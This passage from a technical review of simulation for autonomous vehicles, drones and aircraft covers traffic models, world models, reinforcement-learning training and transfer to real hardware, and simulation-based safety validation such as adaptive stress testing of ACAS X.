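where *N* is the force pressing the wheel into the ground and *A* is the area of contact. The cohesion *c* measures how well the soil sticks together, and the friction angle *φ* measures how strongly its grains resist sliding over each other. An earlier version used only a friction coefficient multiplied by *N*, which represented the change from rolling to sliding less accurately.

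For example, suppose each wheel carries 100 newtons on level ground and has a contact area of 0.01 square metres, and the ground has a cohesion of 1,000 pascals and a friction angle of 30 degrees. The maximum grip is 10 + 58 = 68 newtons per wheel. If the wheels share the load equally, the rover can climb a slope of about 35 degrees, compared with 30 degrees without cohesion.

Jain and colleagues compared the ROAMS simulator with two real rovers. One drove along a 45-degree arc on flat ground, and its final wheel angles differed from the simulated ones by about 2.1%. The team did not measure where the rover ended up. The other drove up a 13.4-degree ramp. The simulated distance was within 1.6% of the real one, but two of the suspension angles were off by 27% and 30%. The team thought calibration problems on the real rover might partly explain these errors.

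The 1.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had tried several friction coefficients and found that 0.6 matched this same run well. The ramp was also covered with plywood, so the run did not test the soil formula.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Other drivers are harder to model than wheels, which obey fairly simple laws. The easiest way to put realistic traffic into a simulator is log replay, in which all other road users repeat their movements from a recorded drive. *DriveE2E* (2025), a test suite that uses log replay, lists realism, reproducibility and efficiency among its advantages.

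Recorded traffic cannot react to the simulated car. When that car does something different from the car in the recording, the other vehicles still move as they did in the recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes that closed-loop runs quickly diverge from the recording in this way.

In a lane-change example, the recording shows a car staying in the slow lane at 20 metres per second while another approaches in the fast lane at 25. In the simulator, the software under test moves the car into the fast lane 15 metres in front of the other and stays at 20 metres per second. The last column shows the case where the other driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared until the speeds match.

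| Time after the lane change (s) | Gap with log replay (m) | Gap if the other driver brakes (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 (collision) | 4 |
| 3.5 | – | 3.75 |

The lane change is rude, but the other driver can avoid a crash by braking gently. If the gap is only 6 metres, it shrinks to 1 metre during the one-second reaction time, and the driver would then have to brake at 12.5 metres per second squared, well above the 7.8 that a dry road allows. The software under test is at fault for that crash. Log replay records a collision in both cases, so its results do not distinguish the unsafe lane change from the merely rude one.

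Li and colleagues ran four driving systems through the same scenes, first with traffic replayed from recorded logs and then with traffic that reacts. With replayed traffic, 39 to 47% of runs ended in a collision, depending on the system, mostly because a replayed car drove into the tested one. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Only 6% of the rear-end collisions in replay followed hard braking by the tested car.

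They also say in their abstract that log replay undercounts collisions that the tested car causes. These collisions rose from 113 to 139, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Traffic that reacts

A reactive traffic model calculates each road user's next move from the current situation. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers published in 2000:

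acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *v₀* the driver's desired speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap, *s\**, grows with *v* and Δv. The other parameters are the driver's maximum acceleration *a*, comfortable braking *b*, gap when stationary *s₀* and time gap *T*.

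The formula works well for ordinary following but can fail in a lane change. With a = 1.5, b = 2, s₀ = 2, T = 1 and a preferred speed of 25 metres per second, the wanted gap in the example is 63 metres, but the actual gap is 15 metres. The formula therefore gives braking of about 27 metres per second squared, more than three times what the tyres can provide. Unless the simulator caps the braking, the follower will avoid crashes that no real driver could, so dangerous lane changes will look safe.

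In *Towards learning-based planning*, the rule-based reactive cars follow the centre of their lane, and pedestrians and cyclists don't react because their behaviour is hard to model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based cars with ones controlled by a neural network. Li and colleagues added pedestrians, modelled on recorded crossings, who use the speed and distance of approaching cars to decide when to cross. In their tests, when the car gave way, the pedestrians started crossing earlier in 92% of cases.

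Learned traffic can look realistic and still react badly. For *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 situations in which a self-driving car departs from the recording, including 900 with a sideways departure such as a lane change. They chose situations that would cause conflicts, and log replay produced a collision in 83% of them. The best learned model, TrajTok, reduced the average number of cars that hit the self-driving car through their own fault from 0.98 to 0.14 per situation.

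When TrajTok controlled every car, including the self-driving one, that average was only 0.01. It could then coordinate all the cars, which is impossible when other software is driving one of them. The usual test of realism, in which the model controls everyone, therefore makes learned traffic look much better at avoiding crashes than it will be in use. Zhang and colleagues also found that further training made one model more realistic but its reactions slightly worse.

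Some researchers still prefer log replay for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but replays recordings in its tests, arguing that reactive traffic would mix its own errors with those of the system under test. The objection is fair, because when Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, about half the runs changed between collision and no collision, compared with 5 to 6% when they repeated the runs without the change. The replacement also changed the amount of traffic, so the comparison overstates the effect of driver behaviour alone. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their own traffic behaves like real drivers.

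Log replay makes sense while the tested car stays close to the recorded drive. It is wrong so often for lane changes that aren't in the recording that an imperfect reactive model is better for them.

### Rebuilding a recorded scene

The simulator must also provide surroundings for the tested car's sensors to detect. Artists can build a virtual city by hand, but this is expensive and the result doesn't look quite like a real street. Many newer simulators instead reconstruct a real scene from recorded camera and lidar data.

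Gaussian splatting, a common method, represents the scene as a large collection of soft, semi-transparent coloured blobs. A program draws the blobs from the viewpoint of the camera that recorded the scene, compares the result with the real picture, and adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes and colours to reduce the difference. After many rounds, it can draw the scene from new viewpoints. Moving cars and people have their own blobs, so the simulator can move them.

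The recording only covers what the cameras captured, so the far side of a parked van may be missing. Distances can also be wrong even when the picture looks perfect from the recorded position. Suppose a post is 10 metres ahead, but its blobs are at 12 metres on the same line of sight. If the camera moves 0.3 metres sideways, the direction to the post is wrong by only 0.3 degrees, but at 3 metres the error is 2.7 degrees. Recorded views from different directions can correct such errors, but a car driving straight towards an object records it from nearly the same direction every time.

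Li and colleagues used the driving systems' own object detectors to measure how much reconstructed images reduce detection performance. The detector in one system, UniAD, scored 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on reconstructed images viewed from the recorded path and 0.242 on those viewed from 3 metres to the side. Most of the drop therefore occurred even when the car stayed on the recorded path. A neural network had already processed the reconstructed images to repair blur and holes.

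The simulator marks each step as trusted or not. For UniAD, a step is trusted if the car is less than 3 metres to the side of the recorded path and within 10 degrees of its heading. For another system, VAD, the sideways limit is 2 metres. A traffic lane is typically about 3.5 metres wide, so the lane change in the earlier example would end outside both limits. The limits are based on comparing images away from the path with images on it, so a trusted step is not necessarily close to reality.

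The way a simulator draws a single car can change a test result. *RECAST* (2026) tested the same driving system in the same scenes, with another car in the same starting state, and changed only how the other car was drawn. The results differed, including how often the tested car avoided a collision.

### Generating the missing views

A world model is a neural network trained to generate what a camera would record next, given the vehicle's actions. It has learned from large amounts of video what streets, vans and posts usually look like, so it can fill in views that no camera recorded. For example, the far side of a parked van will probably look plausible but may not match the real van.

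The chipmaker NVIDIA trained one on about 21,000 hours of driving. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes how it works inside a closed loop:

1. The driving system chooses a path.
2. An ordinary simulator moves the car and the other road users along their paths.
3. It draws a simple map of the result from the camera's position, with coloured lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and people.
4. The world model turns this map into realistic video, using a text description of the weather and lighting and its memory of earlier frames. At the very start it also receives one real picture.
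5. The driving system receives the video and chooses its next path.

In this arrangement, the world model only generates the images. The ordinary simulator still calculates how the car moves, so the car's motion does not depend on how well the world model has learned physics.

The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, or just over half a second of video, so the simulator has to fix everyone's movements that far in advance. At 20 metres per second, the car travels more than 10 metres before it can respond to anything new, which could matter in an emergency.

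NVIDIA compared the generated video with its own reconstruction-based simulator. The two were about equally realistic near the recorded path, but further from it the reconstruction got much worse, while the generated video stayed fairly stable. However, generated video deteriorates over time. In a 20-second run, a score measuring its difference from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. Generated video also needs much more computing power.

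Both simulators ranked four driving systems in the same order, but NVIDIA counted only incidents within 4 metres of the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. The ranking therefore provides little evidence about views far from that path, which are the main reason to use a world model. NVIDIA also trained a version of its world model to repair reconstructed images, an approach that keeps the measured geometry of the real street.

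### The Waymo World Model

The robotaxi company Waymo introduced its own world model on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from its sister company Google DeepMind. Genie 3 generates an explorable world frame by frame from a text description and the user's actions (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025).

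Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never met. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the form that its own sensors would record. Engineers can control the result in three ways:

- Driving actions make the simulated car take a different route or behave differently from the recorded one.
- The scene layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and what other road users do.
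- Written instructions change the weather or time of day, or create a whole scene.

The model can also start from ordinary dashcam video and generate what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there.

Waymo showed clips of a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a car driving the wrong way. The clips don't establish whether such invented events prepare a car for real surprises. Waymo also showed recorded drives altered to follow new routes, and said that Gaussian splatting breaks down when the new route is too different from the original. NVIDIA's measurements support that point about reconstruction, but they don't show how accurate Waymo's model is.

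The announcement contains no measurements of accuracy, such as error figures for the lidar distances, a comparison of generated and real results for the same drive, or a test of whether the simulated car responds correctly to steering and braking. Waymo also said that a version for longer scenes needs dramatically less computing, but gave no figure.

One suggested use is to find out whether a car that gave way could safely have driven on, which depends on what the other driver would have done. Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed interactions between several independent agents and accurate copies of real places as unsolved problems for Genie 3. Google DeepMind's page for its successor, *Genie 4*, still lists both. Waymo may have reduced these problems with its extra training and layout controls, but it has not published evidence of this.

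### Testing whether generated worlds obey physics

In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that no driving world model was best at everything. Models with convincing textures often broke the laws of physics, while those with stable geometry tended to get behaviour wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly how well world models reproduce vehicle physics. They used CarSim and CARLA to create videos with five types of vehicle, four levels of road friction, four speeds and three manoeuvres, including emergency braking and a lane change. Twelve world models then generated videos from the same starting pictures. The team used a program to recover the car's motion from each video and compared it with the known motion. They also checked whether the acceleration stayed within the limit set by the road's grip and whether the car responded correctly to changes such as a more slippery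 surface.

Ten of the twelve models got the path roughly right, scoring within 20% of the true videos. They did worse on grip and on responding to changed conditions. The best, DrivingWorld, reached 92% of the true videos' score, the next two reached 83% and 81%, and the rest 78% or less. Visual quality was a poor guide to these scores, since DrivingWorld ranked only ninth on it.

DrivingWorld's lead may be partly due to how the models were tested. Wang and colleagues gave the specialised driving models the car's path, but gave the general models only a written caption. A model that faithfully follows a correct path will get much of the physics right without having learned it. The measurements are also imprecise. Even the true videos stayed within the grip limit in only 90% of frames, because the program made errors in recovering the motion.

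The same ranking put the model Cosmos-Dreams, for which Wang and colleagues cite NVIDIA's report, in tenth place. It too was given only a caption. This low rank matters much less in NVIDIA's own set-up, where a separate simulator provides the motion, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who let the world model decide how the car moves.

Tests of how a world model responds to actions are less developed. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) points out that existing physics tests rarely cover cases where a user's action should have a specific physical consequence, such as a collision with an object in the way. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a world model should produce the right spread of possible futures. After the 15-metre lane change, most drivers would brake, but a few would be looking at their phones and would not brake in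 time. A world model in which every driver brakes could make the lane change look safer than it is, even if its physics were perfect.

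## Training a control policy in simulation

A policy trained in a simulator where every other driver brakes in time may learn to make risky lane changes, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well in the simulator.

### Reinforcement learning, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained Swift, a racing drone, in this way:

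1. Observation: the policy receives 31 numbers. Fifteen describe the drone's position, velocity and attitude, 12 give the positions of the next gate's four corners, and four repeat the policy's previous action.
2. Action: a small neural network turns these into four numbers, which set the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes.
3. Reward: the simulator moves the drone and calculates a score. The drone earns points for getting closer to the gate, keeping its camera on the gate and flying smoothly. It loses 5 points if it hits a gate or the ground, and the run ends.
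4. Parallel runs: 100 simulated drones fly at once, starting from random gates, for up to 1,500 steps each.
5. Update: a second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. If an action turns out better than predicted, the training algorithm makes the policy more likely to choose it again, and if worse, less likely. The drones then fly with the updated policy.

Swift trained for 100 million steps, a million on each of 100 simulated drones, in 50 minutes on one workstation. The critic could use the drone's exact simulated position, which isn't available in real flight, because only the policy has to run on the real drone.

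The training algorithm tries to maximise the average total reward:

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ) for each run

*θ* is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy's network, *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *ξ* is the set of simulator parameters, such as mass, drag and delay, and p(ξ) is the range of values engineers choose for them. *E* is the average over many runs. The policy adapts to a single simulated drone if p(ξ) allows only one value for each parameter, but has to do well on average across all the values if p(ξ) allows many.

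The drone from the first section, whose controller has a single gain *K*, illustrates this average. Suppose its engineers don't know whether the real drone has a one-step delay and consider both cases equally likely. The reward at each step is minus the squared height error, and *γ* is 1. The table shows the sum of the squared errors from step 1 onwards, so lower numbers are better.

| Gain *K* | Without delay | With one step of delay | Average |
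|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best without delay) | 0 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 0.47 (best with delay) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.54 (best on average) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The compromise works in both cases but is the best choice in neither.

### Exploiting the simulator's errors

A gain of 1 scores perfectly only because the simulator leaves out the delay. Training searches a huge number of possible behaviours for the highest score, so it tends to find those that the simulator scores too highly. In the simple car model from the previous section, which ignores the limits of tyre grip, a policy rewarded for speed would learn to take bends too fast for a real car.

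Something similar happened with a racing drone at Delft University of Technology. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe an early policy that switched the motors almost exclusively between minimum and maximum power, which made them overheat. Their simulator calculated the motors' speed but not their temperature, so training didn't penalize the policy for overheating them. They don't call this exploitation, but it fits the pattern. They added a penalty for large, sudden changes in the motor commands, but this fix depended on someone first noticing that the motors were getting too hot.

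A badly chosen reward can cause strange behaviour even in an accurate simulator. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), the wheeled robot sometimes drove backwards near its goal. The researchers attributed this to the reward, which penalised reversing no more than turning, so a better physics model would not have helped.

### Three remedies and their costs

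Engineers can fit the simulator to measurements, learn a correction from real data, or vary the simulator's parameters during training. Many teams combine these methods.

To fit their simulator, Bahnam and colleagues recorded high-speed flights and calculated the thrust, drag and other parameters that best matched the recordings. They also removed the drone's propellers and threw it spinning into the air to measure how rotation about one axis affected rotation about the others. Kaufmann and colleagues fitted Swift's aerodynamics to flights on the race track itself, and their simulator predicted individual motor commands to within 1%.

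Careful fitting is sometimes enough on its own. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a policy trained without varying the simulator's parameters transferred to a real drone. But fitting takes flight time and sometimes expensive instruments, and a different vehicle needs new measurements. Fitting also adjusts only the terms already in the model, so more flight data would not have made the Delft simulator predict motor temperature.

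A learned correction can supply some of what the model lacks:

real acceleration ≈ simulated acceleration + correction(state, thrust)

Kaufmann and colleagues flew Swift for about 50 seconds while external motion-capture cameras measured its true movement. At each moment in the simulator, they corrected the drone's acceleration by the average difference between real and simulated acceleration at the five most similar moments in the recordings. A separate statistical model reproduced the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, including their drift over time. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

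The 50 seconds of flying took little effort, but the team needed a motion-capture system and a policy that could already fly the real drone. The correction was also specific to one drone on one track, and Swift could fail if conditions such as the lighting changed. Repeating the whole process with new flights changed the lap time by only 0.02 seconds.

The third remedy, parameter randomisation, draws new parameter values for each run, as in the formula above. It needs no extra flights, but it can make the policy more cautious. Bahnam and colleagues trained their most reliable network, M23, with most parameters varying by up to 50% in either direction. It completed 88.4% of its 43 real flights but took at least 23 seconds to fly two laps. The fastest network, M16, was trained with smaller variations in many parameters and took 16.56 seconds.

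The wider ranges explain only part of that difference. Another network, M19, trained with nearly the same ranges as M23 but was about four seconds faster. The team had also given the networks different rewards. Like fitting, randomisation cannot account for effects that the simulator leaves out, because it can vary only what the simulator includes.

### Racing drones

In 2022 Swift, using only its own sensors, raced three human champions around a 75-metre lap with seven gates. The humans had a week to practise. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. It lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two because it was slower.

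Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with three other controllers in simulation. One had trained in an idealised simulator, another with randomised physics and sensor errors, and the third followed a fastest path calculated in advance. All four could finish a lap in the idealised simulator. When the team added more realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, only Swift could still finish one.

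This test favoured Swift, which had trained on the same model of sensor errors used to make the test harder. The other controllers improved when the team gave them that model too, but only Swift finished reliably. One version of randomisation failed in this test, which doesn't show that randomisation fails in general.

The Delft team relied heavily on randomisation when it won at a drone-racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones and banned motion capture, so the team couldn't learn a correction the way Kaufmann and colleagues had. The Delft policy, a network with three layers of 64 neurons, set the power of all four motors directly, 500 times a second.

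The training simulator was fairly simple. It advanced time in steps of 0.01 seconds, five times as long as the real drone's control cycle, and treated the drone as a single point when checking for collisions. The simulated gates were only 0.40 to 0.55 metres wide, compared with 1.5 metres for the real ones. The narrow gates forced the policy to aim close to the centre, which left room in the real gates for the drone's width and for errors in its estimated position.

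The drone won the time trial for AI teams and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, reaching about 100 kilometres per hour. It was clearly faster than the humans, whose best time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, but the tournament also tested who could avoid crashing. None of its human opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and in the final the AI drone didn't record one either.

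Simulation predicted the drone's average times closely but its crash rates less well, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in estimating position from camera images. The network that won the time trial crashed in two of its seven flights because the acceleration exceeded the 16 g limit of the drone's accelerometer. The drone finished all three flights in which it switched to its physics model's predicted acceleration at such moments.

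Robotics researchers call this zero-shot transfer because the policy did no further training on the real drone. The policy still depended on real data. The team had used data from real flights to develop the simulator, and after a crash or repair it flew one of its safer networks around the track to recalibrate the camera.

In later work, the neural network does more of the job. *Dream to Fly* (2025) trained a policy to fly directly from camera images. In the real-world test, a drone carried out the commands, but the images still came from a simulator. The drone's path was very similar to the simulated one, which is good evidence for the physics model but doesn't show whether the policy would work with a real camera. *SkyDreamer* (2025) used a real camera and produced motor commands directly. Its policy also estimated the drone's physical parameters during flight, which reduces the need to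 compromise between all the drones it might be flying. The researchers tested this with a full battery and a partly drained one.

In the next Abu Dhabi final, in January 2026, Minchan Kim, a human pilot, beat an AI drone from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five heats to four after the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. In TII's own account, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), the TII researcher Aaesha Al Shehhi said unfamiliar lighting and other drones nearby could make an AI drone lose control. She said the team had trained its models with disturbances, but "you only discover the problems after the flight".

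Delft's team recorded the second-fastest AI lap, 12.832 seconds to TII's 12.032, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. The team also won the main race between several AI drones. It had come third in that event in 2025, when its drone could not detect the others and flew into one.

A team from the University of Illinois didn't reach the final. It moved its software to a supplied drone built to the same specification as its own and found that the sensor delays varied too much. Smith (2025) reports in *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition* that the drone crashed in a test flight. The team had built its software from existing libraries, so its experience provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, but it shows that even nominally identical drones can behave differently.

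### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force can program to handle like other aircraft. It became a test aircraft for AI pilots that had first learned to fight in simulation.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a virtual competition in August 2020. The winning AI, from Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight, according to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how one entrant trained separate policies for different parts of a fight and switched between them.

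In December 2022, AI pilots from four developers flew the real X-62A with a safety pilot on board. Their opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it did not specify.

The developers then changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. In less than a year they went from installing the first AI pilots to the first dogfights between an AI and a human in the air. The number of lines is only a rough guide to how wrong the simulator was, since developers can also change software to add abilities or safety limits.

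The Air Force Research Laboratory described how the team flew an AI pilot, updated it using the flight data, and flew the new version within hours. The team could do this safely because the aircraft had a safety trip system, an automatic cut-out. In a later project on evading missiles, engineers replayed each flight in simulation to find where predicted and actual behaviour differed, then corrected the code, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests Aboard U.S. Air Force*.

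The X-62A flights therefore show that AI pilots trained in a simulator can control a real fighter jet, but not that they can fly it well without changes. None of these accounts gives comparable scores from simulation and flight, so they are weaker evidence about transfer than the drone races.

The X-62A tests also left out some of the hardest problems. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. Its AI pilots had no task comparable to estimating position from camera images, where errors caused crashes in the drone races.

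Another way to limit the harm from a bad policy is to check its commands before the aircraft carries them out. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that gradually takes over when a command would break a safety limit. It passed all 14 test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so the tests do not show how the software would handle an AI pilot's mistakes.

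### When transfer works without real-world practice

Real-world results from 2025 and 2026 range from perfect to very poor. In *One Phase Is Enough* (2026), robot policies trained entirely in simulation succeeded in every real trial of picking up a cube. This was the simplest of three tasks, and the result comes from the best of several training runs. In *UniBYD* (2025), a robot hand succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation but only 62% in reality.

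Small design choices can matter more in reality than in simulation, so a policy that looks usable in simulation may fail on a real robot. In *FetchMan* (2026), a humanoid robot trained only in simulation walked to objects and picked them up in 73.3% of real attempts. Replacing the network that processed its camera images lowered its success rate in simulation from 67% to 42%. On the real robot, the version with the replacement never completed the whole task.

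Differences between simulated and real images often cause trouble. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid policy trained on simulated data succeeded in 35% of real attempts, compared with 40% for one trained on real data. The researchers then paired real images with the actions from simulation. The results suggested that the simulated actions transferred and that the mismatch in images remained an important problem.

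*Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) avoided this problem by training a small policy, without image input, to correct the movements of a larger policy that uses images. The researchers trained one version of the larger policy for the simulator and one for the real robot, using the same human demonstrations, so both made similar mistakes, such as stopping short of a cube. Corrections learned in simulation then worked on the real robot. The method depends on the simulator reproducing the real robot's mistakes, so it can't be expected to fix those that happen only in reality.

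Handling objects can be hard even in a carefully reconstructed workspace. *AffordSim* (2026) took five policies trained on simulated data and tested them on a real robot arm. The best policy succeeded in 25% of attempts overall. Its success rate was 40% for placing a banana on a plate but 10% for hanging a mug on a rack. The tasks that were hard in reality had also been hard in simulation, so the low scores aren't by themselves evidence of a large simulation-to-reality gap.

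It is difficult to simulate how clothes bend and fold. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding competition, says that the simulator was too different from reality for zero-shot transfer. The policy had also adapted to quirks of the simulator. Its developer trained it further for a real robot but never had access to the one used in the final, so the policy had to handle a second change of robot, lighting and camera position.

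A policy can fail at even a simple obstacle if its training included nothing similar. The wheeled robot that sometimes reversed near its goal reached it in 60% of indoor trials and 40% of outdoor trials, though there were only ten trials in total. Most failures were collisions with obstacles unlike those in its training, including a small square kerb.

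## Searching simulated conditions for control flaws

The wheeled robot's trouble with kerbs showed up within ten trials, but a fault that causes one failure in a million runs can go unnoticed for years. On a car or an airliner, it could still kill people. Engineers look for such faults by choosing which simulated conditions to run, and some methods need thousands of times fewer runs than others.

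### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet's true death rate is *F* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than human drivers, it has to drive so far that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

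(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, *n* is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test, even by chance, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer fleet would need even longer because it would have fewer deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is below a limit.

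The calculation wrongly treats all miles as equal. Coley, Fulker and McConachie (2019), in *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing*, point out that driving 8.8 billion miles on spacious, well-marked motorways wouldn't show that a car can cope with a crowded city. They add that complex systems usually fail through a combination of factors, such as bad weather, an odd move by another driver and a sensor near its limit. Such combinations are rare on the road and hard to recreate there.

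A simulator can cover far more miles than road tests can. By February 2019, Waymo had driven over 10 million miles on real roads and over 7 billion in simulation, according to figures that Coley and colleagues cite. But if the simulated traffic is ordinary, most simulated miles will be as uneventful as real ones.

### Lists of scenarios

A direct way to find control flaws is to list the situations that matter and simulate each one. Projects such as PEGASUS and StreetWise have built shared libraries of driving scenarios. A typical entry might be a car cutting in, with a range of speeds and gaps. Common file formats let different simulators run the same scenarios, with OpenDRIVE describing the roads and OpenSCENARIO describing what moves on them.

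A list of test conditions is easy for engineers to rerun and for a regulator to inspect, but it grows quickly. Ten factors with five values each give almost 10 million combinations, so engineers have to leave most of them out. The list also contains only the conditions that engineers thought of. Remote Agent's testers, for example, would have left out the spacecraft's slowest turns.

### Random sampling

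Engineers can instead let the computer draw the conditions at random, from a distribution meant to match real operation, and count the failures. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the typical error of the estimate after *n* runs, as a fraction of *p*, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

For rare failures, the relative error is close to 1/√(np), where *np* is the expected number of failures. About a hundred failures therefore give a relative error of 10%, however rare they are, but collecting that many can take a very large number of runs. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that when *p* is tiny, the estimate will most likely be exactly zero unless *n* is huge.

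Suppose a drone meets one gust in each run. Gust strength, on some scale, is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the controller fails whenever the gust is above 4.75. The probability of failure is then 1.02 in a million. A team that made a million runs would still have a 36% chance of seeing no failures. To estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10%, it would need about 98 million runs. If each run takes 10 seconds, that is 31 years on one computer, or 11 days on a thousand.

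### Searching for a broken rule

Unlike random sampling, an optimiser can use the result of each run to guide the search if the simulator reports how close the run came to breaking a safety rule, as well as whether it broke it.

In the earlier lane change, the tested car pulls in 15 metres ahead of a faster one. Suppose the other driver's reaction time can vary, and the rule is that the cars must stay at least 1 metre apart.

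| Other driver's reaction time (s) | Smallest gap (m) | Margin to the rule (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The first two runs both pass, but the second passes by a smaller margin, so an optimiser would try a longer reaction time and find the failure. When many conditions can vary at once, the optimiser uses changes in the margin in the same way to decide how to adjust them.

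Each run of a detailed simulator can take a lot of computation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a surrogate, a fast statistical model fitted to the results so far, to reduce the number of runs. The surrogate predicts which conditions are likely to cause failures, the simulator runs a case under those conditions, and the new result improves the surrogate.

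An optimiser can get stuck where every small change makes things safer, so a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. It can also find crashes that don't need fixing because no software could avoid them, such as when an oncoming car swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. Like a training algorithm, an optimiser will exploit the simulator's errors. With log replay, where the cars behind the tested car never brake for it, the optimiser would report many crashes caused by lane changes that would be harmless on a real road.

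### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead of any failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of a coming collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their height. The FAA was still developing ACAS X at the time to replace an older system, TCAS.

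The method is reinforcement learning turned against the system under test. The learning algorithm controls the surroundings, here the way the pilots fly before they respond to a warning, and its score has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the smallest distance between them
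- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of what the pilots did.

The logarithms penalise unlikely behaviour. Suppose a drone fails when the gusts in four successive seconds add up to 4, and each gust follows a standard normal distribution. A gust of strength *x* then adds −x²/2 to the score, apart from a constant. One gust of 4 and three calm seconds lower the score by 8, whereas four gusts of 1 lower it by only 2. The second sequence is about 400 (e⁶) times as likely, so the search would return it.

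The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden. Lee and colleagues got around this by controlling only the random seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight. For each encounter, the search repeated these steps up to 2,000 times:

1. It chose a seed for the next second of flight, which fixed how the pilots would fly.
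2. The simulator moved forward and returned the probability of that behaviour, the distance between the aircraft and whether a near collision had occurred.
3. At the end of the flight, the search added up the score and updated its estimate of how promising each choice of seed had been.
4. On the next flight it favoured the promising choices, with a bonus for those it had rarely tried.

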